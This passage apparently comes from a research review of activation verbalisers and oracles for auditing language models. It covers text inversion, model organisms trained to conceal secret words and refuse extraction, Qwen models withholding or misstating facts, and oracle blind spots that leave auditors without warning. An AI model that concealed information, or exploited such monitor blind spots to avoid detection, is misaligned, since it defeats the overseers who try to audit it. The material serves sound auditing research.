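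A verbaliser may also work on activations from a layer it wasn't trained on. Bazzani and Mossing trained theirs on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but for six secret words it did better with activations from an early layer.

### Does the description come from the activation?

A verbaliser can give a correct answer that contains only what the auditor could have read in the transcript. Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, call this text inversion. Suppose a model has just written about modular arithmetic and is about to reconsider. If an oracle reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may only have recovered the nearby words. More than half of an oracle's training examples reward recovering nearby text.

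Jakkli and colleagues tested the public oracle for Qwen3-32B on tasks where nearby words would not help. In one test, they gave Qwen3-32B problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, then selected 54 fragments of its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that could have come from either version. The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact.

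In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8369. In a third test, the oracle had to judge whether the model had changed its answer to please the user. Its AUROC was 0.60 on 20 transcripts, too few for a precise estimate. A probe reached 0.77, but on the same examples used to train it, so it is unclear how much information about the change the activations contained.

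In the most direct test, Jakkli and colleagues took cases where the oracle had correctly explained why the model was about to reconsider, and edited the earlier reasoning so that a different explanation would be correct. They did not change the tokens the oracle read. In 15 edited transcripts, whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, the new answer repeated a keyword from immediately before those tokens.

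A verbaliser can also answer from information in its own weights. Qwen3 models have learned facts about Tiananmen Square and the persecution of Falun Gong but often withhold or misstate them. Jakkli and colleagues hoped that an oracle could recover these facts from the activations. Its answers did mention them, but the oracle began as a copy of Qwen3, so it had learned the same facts. An ordinary copy of Qwen that saw only the transcript did about as well, and it gave more detail on two of the three topics. The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Training it to answer questions had apparently weakened its censorship.

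Using a verbaliser from another family wouldn't remove this problem, because most large models have learned about Tiananmen Square. It might also make the answers harder to interpret. If a Qwen verbaliser described Llama's activations evasively, the auditor would have to work out which model the evasiveness came from.

The oracle did detect some things that weren't visible in the text. When Jakkli and colleagues steered a model very weakly towards talking like a pirate, its text hardly changed. The oracle detected the change, but a language model reading the text did not. The conference version of their work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends, as standard checks, including tasks that text inversion can't solve and repeating each test with the activations removed. Better training data may also help. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports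 that training on the model's own outputs and on questions that text inversion can't answer led to modest but significant reductions in vagueness and false claims.

### Three answers to the same text

Torrielli and colleagues' organisms provide good evidence against the text-inversion objection. Four of the prompts asked for the secret without containing any of the three secret words, so the three organisms built on each base model processed the same text. A verbaliser that only recovered text would have described their activations alike. Instead, the descriptions named the organism's own word at 12 to 25 per cent of the positions in these prompts, and another organism's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. The verbaliser's own knowledge can't explain this difference, because the same verbaliser described all three organisms.

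The correct word therefore appeared at least four times as often as a wrong one. Other words might give a less clear result, as "book" did in the earlier study of secret-keeping models, so an auditor needs to know how often a verbaliser produces each word by default.

This reply is convincing for secret words, but it doesn't overturn Jakkli and colleagues' results. An organism that is always preparing to hint at "moon" is likely to represent that word throughout a conversation, and a verbaliser needs only one word to report it. Explaining why a model is about to change its answer requires several facts and how they relate. The two groups also tested different tools, an autoencoder and an oracle. Together, the results suggest that verbalisers can read some concealed concepts, but an auditor can't assume that any particular explanation comes from the activations.

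Reading a whole transcript this way takes a lot of compute, because each description is about 130 tokens long. Torrielli and colleagues found a way to choose which positions to read that takes little compute and uses only the chat format, such as which tokens mark the start of a reply. On three of their four datasets, reading the best 5 per cent of positions was about 96 per cent as successful as reading them all.

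### Blind spots that training creates

In the tests on fine-tuned copies, the verbalisers had trained on a model without the trait they later had to find. An auditor who receives only the finished model may not have a version without the trait. In *Activation Oracles significantly underperform*, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested oracles trained on a model that already had the trait.

The experiment used seven versions of OLMo-2-1B with a preference for Italian food and seven with a fixation on military submarines, trained by different methods. An oracle trained on one of the Italian-food models rarely detected that preference in any of the seven, but it detected the submarine fixation about as well as an oracle trained on the ordinary model did. An oracle trained on a submarine model showed the reverse pattern, rarely detecting the submarine fixation but detecting the preference for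 Italian food.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. Write an activation as

activation = m + q + d

where m is common to all the model's activations, q comes from the trait, and d depends on the prompt. Every training question concerns the prompt, so the oracle learns to describe d and ignore whatever is always present. An oracle trained on an ordinary model learns to ignore m, so q stands out when it reads a copy with the trait. If the training model already has the trait, the oracle learns to ignore q as well.

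Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the same effect with secret words in Qwen3-8B. They compared three kinds of oracle on organisms that were trained only on the guessing game and readily gave hints.

| Model whose activations trained the oracle | Secret words recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| An organism with a different secret word | 71% |
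| An organism with the same secret word | 35% |

The 94 per cent is much higher than Karvonen and colleagues' 21 per cent on Gemma. One likely reason is that 90 per cent of the Gemma organisms' training data was ordinary chat, which probably made the secret less prominent. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained organisms to refuse all attempts to extract the word, every kind of oracle did worse and the gaps between them narrowed.

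The blind spot was specific to the word. When an oracle trained on a "leaf" organism read an organism with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", it gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. A linear probe could still read the missing word from the oracle's activations, so the information had reached the oracle. Removing the LoRA changes from layers 18 to 23 made the word more likely again. The oracle was usually confident in its wrong answer, so an auditor would get no warning.

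A forum summary of *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* says the oracle failed because it kept the organism's tendency to hide the word. The paper's appendix makes that doubtful, because it describes every oracle as a LoRA adapter on Qwen3-8B and states that only the source of the training activations differed. If the oracles did start from the ordinary model, they had no such tendency to keep, and Fornasiere and colleagues' explanation fits better.

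These results are from small models with artificial traits that were fully present throughout the oracle's training. A trait that emerges gradually might cause a weaker blind spot. Still, the results give an auditor a reason to want a verbaliser from an unrelated model, which wouldn't have learned to ignore the target's traits. It has this advantage only if it can read the target's activations without being trained on them.

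### How a Qwen model reads Llama

Karvonen and colleagues mention two earlier projects in which a verbaliser read a different model's activations. One found that models explain their own computations better than another model can. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tests how large this gap is.

Its main version uses Qwen3-4B as a decoder to answer questions about activations from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. A separate network, the adapter, turns each Llama activation of 4,096 numbers into 64 vectors of Qwen's width. The decoder receives these vectors before the question, as if they were 64 extra tokens, but does not receive the original text.

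Training has two stages:

1. The decoder stays fixed while the adapter learns to produce vectors from which the decoder can write out the text up to the activation's position. This stage draws on 469,309 passages of at most 64 tokens each.
2. The adapter and a LoRA addition to the decoder train together on 950,716 questions and answers about such passages. A typical question asks for a person's profession or the gist of the text. Another Qwen model wrote the questions and answers.

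Every combination of target model and layer needs its own adapter. The full method repeats both stages for each new target. A version that takes less compute, called adapter-only transfer, keeps the decoder and its LoRA weights from an earlier target and trains only a new adapter.

The table gives BERTScores for reading Llama's activations. BERTScore compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer. Higher is better, and a poor answer can score below zero.

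| How the activations were read | Topic and tone | Facts | Gist | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama as the decoder, both stages | 0.356 | 0.421 | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| Qwen as the decoder, both stages | 0.353 | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.369 |
| Qwen as the decoder, new adapter only | 0.321 | 0.381 | 0.308 | 0.346 |
| Llama's own activation oracle | 0.344 | 0.397 | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Llama with activations inserted into a prompt, no training | 0.016 | −0.322 | −0.009 | −0.147 |

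Qwen decoded Llama's activations almost as well as Llama did. The overall difference of 0.010 was at the edge of statistical significance, and most of it came from questions about facts. The decoder's size mattered about as much as its family. Qwen3-14B scored 0.388 on Llama's activations, slightly higher than Llama's own score on them. Qwen3-4B also scored 0.354 to 0.377 on activations from two Gemma models and the 34-billion-parameter Yi-1.5.

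### How much the cross-family result shows

The result is weak evidence of how similar Llama's and Qwen's activations are. A linear map between the two models would have about 10 million weights, while the adapter has about 241 million and can compute nonlinear functions. With that capacity and hundreds of thousands of examples, it could learn to translate activations even if they were arranged very differently from Qwen's.

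The hope in the 2026 forum study was for a finished tool that would be ready for any new model. Adapter-only transfer comes closest because it keeps the trained decoder unchanged, but the adapter still has to be trained on the new model's activations.

Even a decoder from the same family is unreliable on details. Two language models judged 50 answers to factual questions and rated 64 to 70 per cent at least partly right about the topic, but only 24 to 30 per cent about the details. For questions about the gist, they rated only 4 to 6 per cent of answers at least partly right about the details. The scores reported with these judgements match those of Qwen3-4B reading its own activations, so the errors don't come from crossing families.

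Some errors may come from the decoder's own knowledge. One passage said that Strom Thurmond won the 1960 Democratic primary for the US Senate, but when asked about his political affiliation, the verbaliser answered "Republican", the party he joined in 1964. A trained decoder that received no activations also did fairly well on questions about topic and tone, but much worse on facts and gist, so the factual questions are better evidence that the verbaliser was reading Llama's activations.

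For auditing, the larger problem is that every test question concerns the text Llama had just read, which an auditor normally has already. The first training stage is also text inversion by design. The scores show that Qwen can recover part of this text from Llama's activations, but not that Qwen could name something Llama was concealing. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* includes no model organisms, and there appears to be no published test of whether a verbaliser from one family can find a concealed trait in another.

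Torrielli and colleagues' design would suit such a test. Researchers could train the adapter on ordinary Llama, apply it unchanged to Llama model organisms fine-tuned on different secret words, and compare the answers on identical prompts. A verbaliser from the same family as its target still works after the target is fine-tuned this way, so a Qwen decoder might too.

The test would be harder if the adapter had to train on the organism itself. None of the questions would mention the secret, so the adapter could learn to discard it, just as Fornasiere and colleagues' oracles apparently learned to ignore Italian food. A decoder from another family would not protect the auditor from that blind spot. An auditor who suspects a trait specific to the target would do better to train the adapter on an earlier version of the target that lacks the trait, if one exists.

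### What the shared decoder saves

Using Qwen3-4B to decode a 12-billion-parameter model's activations took 2.7 GPU-hours for one pass through the first stage's data and 11.6 for one pass through the second stage's. Using the larger model as its own decoder took 7.1 and 26.5 GPU-hours. The smaller decoder was slightly less accurate, with a validation loss of 1.66 against 1.60.

These costs are for a single pass. The default settings allow up to 16 passes in the first stage and 10 in the second, so one adapter could take as much as

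16 × 2.7 + 10 × 11.6 = 159 GPU-hours

Training usually stops earlier, when the validation loss no longer improves. Even so, it isn't clear that the method takes less compute than training an ordinary oracle. Karvonen and colleagues trained one for Qwen3-8B, covering three layers, in 10 hours on a newer processor.

The more useful advantage may be that an outside auditor wouldn't need the target's weights. An ordinary oracle starts as a copy of the target, so whoever trains it needs those weights. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* trains on saved activations, and the target only has to process each passage once. A developer could therefore give the auditor a file of activations and keep the weights private. The file would have to cover several hundred thousand passages for each layer the auditor wanted to read, and the auditor would also need activations from the conversations under investigation.
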